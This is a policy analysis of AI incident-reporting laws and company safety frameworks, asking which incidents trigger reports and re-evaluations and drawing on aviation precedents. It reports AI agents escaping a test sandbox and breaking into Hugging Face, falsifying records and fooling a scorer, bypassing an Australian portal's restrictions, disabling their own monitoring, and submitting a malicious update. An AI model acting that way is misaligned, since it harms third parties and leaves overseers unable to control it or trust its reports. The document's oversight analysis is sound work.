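SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act also require developers to notify an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

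The most serious incidents of 2026 happened inside developers' own tests, so it matters whether a law covers internal use. SB 53 requires a report to state whether the incident involved internal use, so an incident can count even if the developer has never released the model. The EU's AI Act covers less internal use, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

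### Does a theft or an escape count if nobody gets hurt?

The FRONTIER Act copies most of California's definition but removes the requirement of death or bodily injury from two categories. Unauthorised access to a model's weights or loss of control would count even if no one was killed or injured.

Suppose a criminal group copies a frontier model's weights in March and secretly uses the model to plan attacks. The developer discovers the theft in April, and the first injury occurs in November. SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft in April. The developer may never have to report it, because it might not learn that its model was involved in the November attack. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would have to report the theft within 72 hours of having good reason to believe in April that it had happened.

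The earlier report is far more useful. In April the authorities could warn likely targets, and evaluators could find out what the thieves can do with a model that has no safeguards. By November, some of the harm they could have prevented has already happened. The example supports Arnold and Llerena's argument that model theft and loss of control should be reportable even if they have caused no harm.

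The injury requirement does exclude trivial cases, however, and the FRONTIER Act has no substitute for it. An engineer who opens a weights file without the right permission has gained unauthorised access, even if the file never leaves the building. A short added condition could exclude such cases. Moran's bill, for example, counts an attempted theft only if the developer reasonably assesses that it had a credible prospect of success, though the bill also counts unauthorised access with no such condition.

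Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act defines "loss of control", which makes that phrase harder to limit. It could mean that a model did something its developer had forbidden, that the developer did not know what the model was doing, or that the developer tried to stop the model and failed. The first reading would include thousands of minor events a year, and the third might include none so far. The choice of reading rarely matters under California's SB 53, which also requires that somebody be injured, but it would decide most cases under the FRONTIER Act.

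### When is deception in a test exempt?

Researchers often design tests to elicit deception from a model. If every deception in such a test counted as an incident, developers that tested thoroughly would file more reports than those that hardly tested. Arnold and Llerena warn that badly designed reporting duties can give companies a reason to skip risk assessments or make them less rigorous.

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act therefore exempt deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit" it. This exemption applies only to the deception category, and it depends on the purpose of the test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes it too broadly when it reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running when its agents escaped. OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure hacking ability, not to find out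 whether agents would deceive OpenAI, so any deception that occurred there should not be exempt.

Disputes about a test's purpose are still likely, because the developer designs the test and can describe its purpose afterwards. If a developer claims it was testing "behaviour under pressure", the exemption might cover almost anything the model did. A test plan written before the run would settle many of these disputes.

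More seriously, the exemption can hide the most important test results. Suppose a developer designs a test to see whether a model will mislead its monitors, and the model does so in nearly every run, under conditions close to its everyday work. SB 53 does not require the developer to report this alarming result as an incident, even though it may already be using the model.

Moran's bill handles this better. It exempts misbehaviour only if the developer elicited it solely through an evaluation designed for that purpose, the model was not in production deployment, and the behaviour does not indicate that the model would act similarly in deployment. Anthropic could hardly have argued that the model's harmful actions in its simulation of the Mythos 5 incident met the last condition, because the same model had already attacked real systems.

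Moran's wording is weak because it relies on somebody judging whether a test result carries over to ordinary use. This is one of the hardest questions in evaluating AI models, and at first the developer would answer it alone. But the bill lets the Secretary of Commerce inspect records to check compliance, which should make it riskier for a developer to decide every unclear case in its own favor.

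### Was the Hugging Face break-in a reportable incident?

The five definitions give different answers.

| Rule | Does the definition fit? | Words that decide it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Arguable, and California says no | "deceptive techniques"; "materially increased catastrophic risk" |
| EU AI Act and Code | Arguable | Serious harm to property; exclusion of research models |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably | "Loss of control" |
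| AI Incident Reporting Act | Yes | Attempting to "obtain unauthorized access" |
| Warner's bill | Probably, but reporting is voluntary | "materially increases the risk" |

Only SB 53 and the EU rules applied in July 2026. The RAISE Act had not taken effect, and the American bills had not become law.

The three categories in SB 53 that require harm do not apply, because there were no known injuries and nothing suggests damage anywhere near $1 billion. The remaining category is deception. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but might equally have used every available means to solve their task without trying to hide what they were doing.

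METR and Redwood's August findings make it easier to argue that the agents used deception, because the agents had falsified records and tried to fool the test's scorer. OpenAI could reply that a scorer is not part of its "controls or monitoring". The agents did get past real controls when they left the sandbox, but by exploiting software flaws, which is not obviously deception.

The catastrophic-risk wording is the biggest obstacle, as Arnold and Llerena also concluded. The break-in was the right kind of event, since California's list includes both unsupervised cyberattacks and escapes from the developer's control. But a developer could argue that a break-in at one company, with limited losses, does not show an increased risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An opponent could point out that hundreds of agents joined an attack nobody had asked for, and that the losses were limited because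 the agents were only trying to pass a test. Both arguments are reasonable, so a developer that preferred not to report would have a fair chance of defending its choice.

California's emergency office agreed. Its deputy director for homeland security, Jonathan Snow, told legislators on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. That was 16 days before METR and OpenAI published their findings about the agents' records. This illustrates a practical fault in the definition. One purpose of a report is to tell the authorities that there may be something to investigate, but deciding whether the fourth category applies can already require investigating whether the agents were deceptive and how much risk they revealed.

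It is uncertain for other reasons whether the incident meets the EU definition. Someone would have to show that Hugging Face suffered serious harm to property, or that the agents exposed personal data in a way that breached fundamental rights. The Code of Practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, which suggests that its drafters had events like this in mind. However, the Act may not apply to the unreleased research model that most of the agents ran on. The case for applying it is stronger for the few agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market.

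The FRONTIER Act probably covers the break-in. The agents escaped from their test environment and attacked another company without OpenAI noticing at the time. Most people would call that a loss of control. OpenAI might argue that it could have shut the agents down at any time, but this is not very convincing because it did not know it needed to.

The incident fairly clearly qualifies under Moran's bill, because the agents sought and gained unauthorised access to systems. The bill's exemption for behaviour elicited "solely" through the design of a test seems hard to apply, since ExploitGym was meant to elicit attacks on the test's own targets, not on Hugging Face. OpenAI could still argue for the exemption on the grounds that it had told the agents to hack. It could also cite its later experiments, in which attacks outside the task became far rarer under product-like conditions.

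Moran's definition would also have applied much earlier. Around May 26, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents using the internet when they were not supposed to. If the bill had been law and the government had designated the model as covered, OpenAI would have had to report this by about June 2, more than five weeks before the break-in began. A report might not have prevented the attack, but someone outside the company would have learned of the warning signs while there was still time to ask for a test. The other definitions would have let OpenAI wait much longer, although an official could perhaps have called the May activity a loss of control under the FRONTIER Act.

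### What would the deadlines have changed for Australia?

On June 18, an OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency. The agent was researching public spending on medicines as part of an internal evaluation. When the portal denied it some information, it got around the restrictions. It saw aggregate statistics and internal file names that were not public, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The government does not believe the agent accessed any personal information.

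OpenAI discovered the breach on August 11 while reviewing its models' past behaviour, TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports. It notified Services Australia on September 10 by emailing a public mailbox. Staff checked that mailbox once a day, and the agency told the country's cybersecurity authorities five days later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) dates the breach to July 18, but a June breach fits the 84-day delay that other outlets report.

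Of the 84 days, 54 passed before OpenAI noticed the breach and 30 after. Reporting deadlines could have shortened only the second period, because they all start from what the developer knows. If the clock had started on August 11, the deadlines would have fallen as follows.

| Deadline | Latest date for a report | Days before September 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours (RAISE Act, FRONTIER Act) | August 14 | 27 |
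| 7 days (AI Incident Reporting Act) | August 18 | 23 |
| 15 days (SB 53) | August 26 | 15 |

These dates apply only if the breach qualifies, and it almost certainly does not under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. No one was injured, and the public accounts do not describe the agent deceiving OpenAI. The FRONTIER Act might apply if getting round a website's restrictions counts as loss of control. Moran's bill fits best, because the agent obtained unauthorised access during a test that OpenAI had not designed to elicit a break-in.

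When a reporting deadline starts could matter as much as how long it is. OpenAI told ITPro that it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts". Under SB 53, the 15 days run from "discovering" a critical safety incident, and a developer could claim that it had discovered nothing until it finished checking. New York's law and the FRONTIER Act leave less room for this claim because their 72 hours can begin once the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, even if it has not confirmed the details.

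Even with an early report, Australia could have waited just as long to learn of the incident unless someone in Washington or at OpenAI decided to tell it. The state laws and the two House bills direct reports to American authorities and do not require the developer to notify the organisation its model broke into. Moran's bill would let the Secretary of Commerce share a report with other US agencies, but it has no procedure for alerting a foreign government.

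OpenAI's disclosure policy did not fill this gap quickly. When the company published its framework for reporting misalignment on September 16, it included six cases but left out the Medicare breach. Tom's Hardware explains that cases affecting third parties go on what OpenAI calls its "Slow Track", where it aims to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. Security concerns can justify delaying a public announcement until the victim has fixed the weakness, but they don't justify delaying a private warning, because the victim can't fix a weakness it doesn't know about.

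A quick warning does not have to be complete. The Australian government was not confident that it understood what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on September 22, according to KBIA. Some rules allow for incomplete early warnings by separating the first notice from the full account. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, developers under the EU Code of Practice send an initial report within 2 to 15 days, updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Moran's bill also provides for supplemental reports.

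The breach in Australia may be a stronger reason to evaluate a model again than its modest harm suggests. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test with their usual safeguards switched off, whereas the agent in Australia was looking up health spending, which is much closer to what ordinary users ask agents to do.

### What have developers reported so far?

There appears to be no public count of reports filed under SB 53. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear" whether any company was complying with the law, according to Mission Local. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, so developers may have filed some without the public knowing. California must publish anonymised, aggregated incident information each year from January 2027. New York's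 first such report is due in 2028.

SB 53's threshold is so high that developers could obey the law and still have nothing to report, so a count of zero would not show that they had broken it. Mission Local reports that the law did not cover the incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed after the Hugging Face break-in, or the episode in which OpenAI's agents took over a German website.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and OpenAI both now want the law to do more. Wiener believes that SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the break-in. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has opened an investigation into the break-in, so the state can look into an incident even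 when its reporting law does not apply.

Lowering the threshold would bring in more reports, but not more informative ones. A report under SB 53 needs to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. That is too little for evaluators to design a good follow-up test. Reports under the EU Code are supposed to include much more, such as the chain of events, the model's involvement and a root-cause analysis.

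Arnold and Llerena would change the basis for reporting as well as the form. They propose that developers report whatever is most likely to change people's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced capabilities in dangerous fields, and failures of safety or security. They would also let regulators drop a type of event from the list of reportable events once its causes are well understood. These changes would bring the reporting threshold much closer to a sensible evaluation threshold, but they would be harder to enforce than a rule about injuries, because a developer and a regulator can honestly disagree about what is surprising.

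## What obliges a developer to evaluate a model again?

Most rules about AI incidents require only that someone file a report. California's SB 53, for example, does not require anyone to test a model again after a critical safety incident. Anthropic voluntarily ran its models again after the incidents it found in 2026.

An incident report leads to a post-incident evaluation only if an official reads it, decides a test could reveal something, and has the power to order one. Someone with access to the model then has to design and run the test. The FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill, and the EU's Code of Practice come closest to connecting these steps. Otherwise, developers mostly evaluate again because a scheduled evaluation is due, they are about to release something, or a model has become more capable.

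### Three kinds of assessment in the FRONTIER Act

Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act, as Obernolte introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives, applies only to "very large" frontier developers, meaning companies that, over the previous three years, took in more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), an outside assessor licensed by the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Developers could wait until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first available IVO.

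In the bill, an "assessment" is a review of whether a developer's safety framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, which may or may not include new tests of a model. An IVO could run such tests, because the developer must give it access to records, staff and systems. But the bill leaves the minimum requirements to later regulations, and each IVO proposes its own methods when it applies for a licence.

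The IVO decides how often to write a regular assessment report, based on how severe the risks are and how they are changing, but it must submit one at least every six months, even if nothing has happened.

The Under Secretary may order an ad hoc assessment at any time. The bill lists three purposes for these assessments: to reproduce or validate earlier findings, to check whether the developer has made the recommended corrections, and to monitor significant changes in risk, "including after a critical safety incident" or a substantial modification. An incident can therefore justify a new assessment but does not require one. The Under Secretary must review every incident report that a developer files, but section 5 sets no deadline for deciding whether to order an assessment and requires no explanation for a decision not to.

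The IVO must send a supplemental report to the developer and the Under Secretary within seven days of concluding that one of its earlier findings no longer holds, such as the finding that the developer was keeping catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. New information, emerging capabilities or material changes to a model may lead it to that conclusion. The same deadline applies if the IVO decides that its recommended corrections would no longer be enough, or that something the developer told the government is no longer accurate.

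| | Regular report | Ad hoc assessment | Supplemental report |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | The passing of time | An order from the Under Secretary, possibly after an incident | The IVO's conclusion that an earlier finding or statement no longer holds |
| Is it compulsory? | Yes | Only if the Under Secretary orders it | Yes, once the IVO reaches that conclusion |
| Deadline | At least every six months | None in section 5 | Seven days after the conclusion |

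The seven days start only once the IVO has reached a conclusion, and it may first need to evaluate the model to find out whether an incident has overturned an earlier finding. In that case, the supplemental report results from a new evaluation and can't trigger it. The IVO's general duty to carry out "ongoing assessment" might lead it to investigate, but the bill does not require it to do so after any particular event.

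The IVO might not hear about the incident. Developers would send incident reports to the Under Secretary, and state attorneys general could sign up to receive them, but the bill does not require developers to send them to the IVO. The IVO can ask for any records it reasonably needs, but it has to know what to ask for. Requiring developers to copy the IVO on every incident report would be an easy fix.

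An IVO would also have mixed incentives. The developer hires it, so it may be reluctant to keep reporting problems. But the Under Secretary can revoke its licence if models it has verified are found to have inadequate safeguards. To keep the licence, the IVO would have to show that it had identified the problem in a report and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make. An IVO worried about its licence might file supplemental reports even on weak evidence.

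If the bill had been in force in July 2026 and the Hugging Face break-in had counted as a loss of control, OpenAI would have had to report it by July 23, because it realised on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible. The Under Secretary could then have ordered an ad hoc assessment with much better access than METR and Redwood had, as they could not run the main research model. An IVO could have argued that this model was one of the "systems" it needed to see, since section 5 also covers models that a developer uses only internally. But the Under Secretary could also lawfully have decided that OpenAI's own investigation was enough.

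The ad hoc power's one real strength is that the Under Secretary can use it after events that fall below the reporting threshold. Members of the public could also report incidents confidentially, so an organisation that an AI agent had broken into could probably alert the government itself, though the Under Secretary would not have to read such reports.

Most of the bill's other deadlines depend on the calendar too. Besides the two IVO reports, the largest developers would normally have to send the government a summary of the risks from internal use four times a year. They would also have to commission an annual audit of whether they follow their own safety framework, and review the framework every year. That makes eight scheduled exercises a year, whether or not there is an incident, not counting the reports they must publish when they release or substantially modify a model.

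### When must a developer update its EU Model Report?

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) requires a developer to give the EU AI Office a Model Report for each general-purpose model that poses systemic risk, roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. In the report, which resembles a safety case, the developer must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold.

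Measure 7.6 of the Code requires the developer to update the report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the justification "has been materially undermined". The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

1. One of the conditions that the developer described has come about.
2. The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances (such as the tools it can use) have changed materially or will do so.
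3. People's use of the model, or its integration into other systems, has changed materially or will do so.
4. Serious incidents or near misses "involving the model or a similar model have occurred".
5. Other developments suggest that the assessment was materially inaccurate, for example because they undermine the validity of earlier tests.

The first of these lets a developer write its own triggers in advance. Suppose a developer argues that a model is safe partly because monitoring software would catch any misbehaviour, and says the argument would be undermined if the monitoring failed. If an agent then switches the monitoring off, as one of OpenAI's agents did in October, the developer has to update the report even if the agent did no harm.

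Measure 7.6 covers near misses as well as serious incidents, so the Code can require a new assessment after an event that the developer did not have to report.

The phrase "a similar model" may also cover another company's model, because elsewhere the Code refers to incidents involving developers' "models or similar models". An incident at OpenAI could then be a reason for Anthropic to reassess one of its own models. Anthropic took a step toward this voluntarily in July 2026, when it searched its own records.

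This wording could also have applied within OpenAI. Even if the EU rules didn't cover the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to update its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part and was similar to the research model. Developers send Model Reports to the AI Office and need not publish them in full, so outsiders may not know whether OpenAI updated this one.

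It is less clear whether an incident is enough by itself. For updates to a developer's overall safety framework, the Code counts incidents and near misses only if they are "likely to indicate" that the risks from a model are not acceptable. Measure 7.6 has no such qualification. Read literally, it might require an update after even a trivial near miss. A developer could reply that the five items are only examples, and that the test is whether the incident undermined the justification. The developer's reading seems better, since the literal one could require thousands of updates a year, but it leaves the developer to decide whether its own safety argument has failed.

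If an update is necessary, the developer must carry out a full risk assessment, not just edit the document. It must identify the systemic risks, analyse each one, and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. The analysis includes model evaluations, so the Code, unlike the FRONTIER Act, connects an incident to tests of the model itself.

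Developers do not have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. After an incident in which an agent hid its actions, for example, evaluators could spend their time testing for deception instead of repeating the bioweapon tests. But a developer that wanted to do as little as possible could also use this provision to carry over nearly all of the earlier assessment.

The Code's timing requirements are also weak. It sets no fixed deadline for updating a Model Report after an incident, only "a reasonable amount of time". It is stricter about planned changes, requiring the developer to complete the new assessment before making the changed model available. After an incident, the model is already on the market, and the Code does not automatically require the developer to withdraw it during the assessment.

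The most capable models also have a fixed schedule. If a model is among a developer's most capable on the market, the developer must give the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, again after a full assessment. It can skip this update in any of three situations:

- The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report.
- The developer will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
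- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk, compared with a reference model whose risks the developer has already assessed.

The exception for unchanged models makes sense for capabilities, because an unmodified model is unlikely to learn a new skill, but it makes less sense for propensities. Anthropic discovered how willing Mythos 5 was to take harmful actions even though the model had not changed. An incident is one of the few things that can lead to such a discovery between scheduled tests. The separate rule on incidents would still apply, provided the developer recognised what the incident meant.

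Between full assessments, developers must run lighter tests, such as automated ones, at points they choose and justify in their safety frameworks. They might define these points by time, computing power used in training, or the number of users with access. Under the Code, they must also take serious incidents into account and assess a model more broadly or deeply if necessary.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The European Commission's powers to enforce the rules were due to begin on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Those powers include requesting access to a model, so the Commission could investigate an incident itself if a developer saw no reason to.

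### What have the companies promised?

AI companies also have their own safety frameworks. The first appeared in September 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve. The frameworks of the three leading US developers rely heavily on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards or closer study. An incident that reveals a bad tendency but no new ability does not fit easily into this design.

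Anthropic relies most on a regular schedule. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, commits the company to a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models the company has released and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. It must include evidence from capability and alignment evaluations of every model it covers.

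Anthropic also promises an extra analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. It promises to publish one within 30 days if it discovers that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than the models already covered. An incident might lead to such a discovery, but the policy does not list incidents as a trigger.

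The evidence in a Risk Report may stop up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may come six months later. If an incident happened the day after the evidence stopped, seven months could pass before a Risk Report had to cover it. Anthropic acted much faster than that in 2026, but its policy didn't require it to.

Google evaluates a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires another full assessment of a later version only if that version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if Google believes the change could undermine its case for accepting the risks. Google runs quicker checks after each round of later-stage training to see whether the new version needs a full assessment.

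Under this rule, Google never has to repeat the full assessment of a model it has not modified, however the model behaves after release. Google says it tries to learn from incidents and uses the lessons to improve its tools, training and response. It also considers the severity of past events when deciding whether its safeguards are good enough. These are sensible uses of incident reports, but Google does not promise a new evaluation after an incident. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, found that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

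OpenAI ties its tests mostly to releases and capability levels. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches a "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings with each frontier release. In May 2026, it added a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU Code, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

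| Developer | On a date | At release | When capabilities change | After an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Risk Report every three to six months | Extra analysis if the model is significantly more capable | Extra analysis if an internal model poses significantly greater risks | Not a listed trigger |
| Google DeepMind | No fixed interval for full assessments | Full assessment before a new model's first outside release | New assessment if the change could undermine the safety argument | Feeds into monitoring and safeguards |
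| OpenAI | EU Code schedule | Publishes findings with each frontier release | Stronger safeguards at "High" and "Critical" | Possible "broader safety review" in complex cases |

The EU schedule also applies to Anthropic and Google, because they have signed the same Code. For all three companies, the Code connects an incident to a new evaluation more clearly than their own frameworks do.

The schedules have changed in different directions. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, from May 2024, aimed to evaluate models at every sixfold increase in effective compute, which counts both computing power and gains from more efficient methods. It also aimed to test after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, or additional training. The 2026 version replaced those numbers with a judgment about whether a model has changed enough to matter. This avoids pointless tests, but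 it makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether Google has missed a necessary one.

Anthropic has moved toward evaluating its models on a schedule. Its May 2025 policy allowed it to deploy a model that was far enough below its capability thresholds or, after adding stronger safeguards and doing a follow-up capability assessment, one that had passed them. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, introduced the Risk Reports, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The new policy lets Anthropic consider its models and safeguards together, but neither policy makes an incident a trigger for a new evaluation.

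The clearest effect of an incident on a company's framework came at OpenAI. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training based on rewards, while it strengthened its safeguards. It was also preparing a new version of its Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Such a pause gives evaluators time to learn something before the developer trains a more capable model. But OpenAI decided to pause after the event, and another company could choose differently.

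### How many models fit into six months?

A six-month cycle is long at the current pace of model releases. In accounts of incidents and follow-up tests between January and September 2026, Anthropic mentioned Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. That is five models in about eight months, or one every seven weeks, so a six-month cycle would span three or four models. The true rate was probably higher, since the list includes only models that came up in connection with the incidents.

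A review of the whole company can stay useful when new models arrive between reports. An IVO under the FRONTIER Act could examine several models and the safeguards they share, and Anthropic's policy already allows it to analyse similar models together. An evaluation of a single model becomes outdated much faster. If evaluators test a model in January and its successor arrives in March, users may learn little from a July report about the model they have used since March.

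Frequent releases also weaken the EU's six-month rule, because a developer can skip the update if a more capable model is less than a month away. If a developer released a more capable model every seven weeks, a randomly chosen deadline would fall less than a month before a release about 60 percent of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because some new models are cheaper or more specialised rather than more capable. But the rule covers only a developer's most capable models, and a model may lose that status before its first six months are up.

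Customers can keep using an older model long after newer ones are released. If the developer does not modify it and people use it in much the same way, an incident may be the only thing that leads anyone to evaluate it again. Frequent releases therefore make the incident trigger more important for older models, even though each release already brings plenty of new testing for the latest model.

Company policies can change within six months too. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy went through five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026. A regulator that wants a stable incident trigger would do better to put it in a law or code than rely on a company's framework.

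### Do the new audit rules mention incidents?

California signed two laws on AI auditing in September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that neither law requires a frontier developer to commission an audit, even after an incident. AB 1405 creates a register of auditors and sets standards for their independence and reports. SB 813 lets the state give qualified organisations a special credential, also under the name IVO. Developers still have some reason to volunteer for an audit, because it may reduce their legal liability.

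Auditors must register starting in January 2029. Governor Newsom has since ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year and asked an expert group how to strengthen the state's AI safety laws. The order also raises the possibility of placing IVOs inside frontier AI companies. An IVO on site could learn of an incident quickly and start preserving evidence, but it would still need to be given the authority to order tests.

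Another new California law, SB 1119, requires companies that run companion chatbots to carry out annual risk assessments and commission independent child-safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*. A date triggers each risk assessment.

The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before release. The government will use a classified benchmark to decide which models qualify, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said the order was meant for models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not minor new versions, as CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases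 scaled-back AI executive order* reports. The order therefore depends on both a planned release and the model's capabilities, so a released model would not qualify just because it misbehaved.

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, to have an internal team check that the controls work, to bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and to put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. The accord creates no new legal requirements, but Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

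Recent incidents seem to have influenced the accord. The companies promised to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", and three of them had already disclosed such behaviour. The four commitments, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes, do not require companies to test a model again after such an incident or at set intervals. Companies must ensure that any issues they identify are fixed, but a developer could do that without testing the model again.

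The external auditor's job is to check whether controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. That would be useful after an agent had disabled a developer's monitoring, but it wouldn't test how often the agent would do this or under what conditions. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also leaves each company to find its own auditor and sets no single testing method.

At a meeting on December 3, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by December 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also announce by then how they plan to introduce controls that stop models from accessing systems in unexpected ways. Each company aims to have its independent board committee meet by January 31, 2027, to review compliance, and has committed to setting minimum standards for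 its internal controls by the same date. The companies could use those standards to specify which incidents require a new evaluation and who has the authority to order it.

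## How do other fields decide which incidents need a special investigation or test?

Aviation and nuclear authorities choose which events to investigate, and US transport rules require workers to take drug and alcohol tests after certain accidents. An EU cybersecurity regulation treats several small incidents as one serious incident if they seem to share a cause.

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, argues that incident rules from other dangerous fields are good templates for AI. Ortega calls frontier AI, nuclear power, aviation and some life-science research "security-critical" because the worst events in each could kill thousands of people within months. Comparable stakes are a reason to want a strong rule, but whether the same rule will work also depends on how well people understand how a technology fails. Nobody has data on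 how often an AI model will break out of a test environment that compares to the decades of data engineers have on emergency generator breakdowns.

### Aviation: some events count whatever the damage

The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (1988) defines an aircraft accident as an occurrence in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft receives "substantial damage". It must happen between the time anyone boards the aircraft intending to fly and the time everyone has left it. An incident is any other occurrence in operating an aircraft that affects or could affect safety.

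Damage is substantial if it impairs the aircraft's structural strength, performance or flight characteristics and would normally require a major repair or a replacement part. Dented skin, small holes, the failure of a single engine, and damage to tires, brakes or wingtips do not count, so a scraped wingtip alone does not make an event an accident.

This definition alone would miss some very dangerous flights. Operators must therefore also notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, immediately after any of a list of "serious incidents". Most of these need not involve any damage. They include:

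- a failure or malfunction of the flight controls
- a fire in flight
- an illness or injury that leaves a required crew member unable to work
- a complete loss of information from more than half of the cockpit displays
- an airliner landing on a taxiway or the wrong runway

An airliner that lands on an empty taxiway may do no harm, but the same mistake could kill hundreds of people if another aircraft were there. Listing the types of event that require investigation keeps the decision from depending on luck. It also makes the decision easier, since a crew knows whether there was a fire but can hardly estimate how likely it was to bring the aircraft down.

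The international definition requires something closer to that estimate. Annex 13, the accident-investigation standard of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, defines a serious incident as one involving "circumstances indicating that there was a high probability of an accident". The UK government uses this wording in *Definition of aircraft accident and serious incident*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010) gives examples, such as a near collision that required an avoidance manoeuvre, but only as guidance.

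Hong Kong's Transport and Logistics Bureau sets out a two-step method for this judgement. Officials first decide whether an accident was the most credible scenario. If so, they assess the defences that remained against it, including the crew, air traffic control, alerts and backup systems. They classify the event as a serious incident if those defences were limited and as an ordinary incident if they were effective.

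Countries still have a lot of discretion over which serious incidents to investigate. In a paper for ICAO, Australia warns that some may go uninvestigated as a result, so that nobody learns from them. *Definition of accident serious incident*, from the international pilots' federation (IFALPA), points to important events that the definitions exclude, such as a fire on a parked, empty aircraft at Heathrow in July 2013. The definition applies only once someone has boarded to fly. The EU's AI Act has a similar gap for models that a developer is still testing.

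After an accident or a listed incident in the US, the operator must preserve the wreckage, flight recordings and documents until the NTSB takes custody or releases them. The operator must file a full report within ten days of an accident, but must file one after a listed incident only if the NTSB asks. A listed incident therefore requires little more of the operator than making a phone call and storing the evidence carefully, and the NTSB can still investigate.

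AI developers and regulators could borrow this combination of a harm threshold and a list of types. If an agent switches off its own monitoring, the people in charge lose information they need to stay in control, a bit like pilots whose cockpit displays go blank. The life sciences have a precedent for sandbox escapes. According to Ortega, US laboratories must notify the National Institutes of Health within 24 hours if an organism escapes containment, even if nobody came close to falling ill.

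Hong Kong's two-step test also works reasonably well on the malicious update that Mythos 5 submitted to an open-source project. The update would count as a serious incident because it was quite credible that the code would reach users, and the main remaining defence was one careful project owner.

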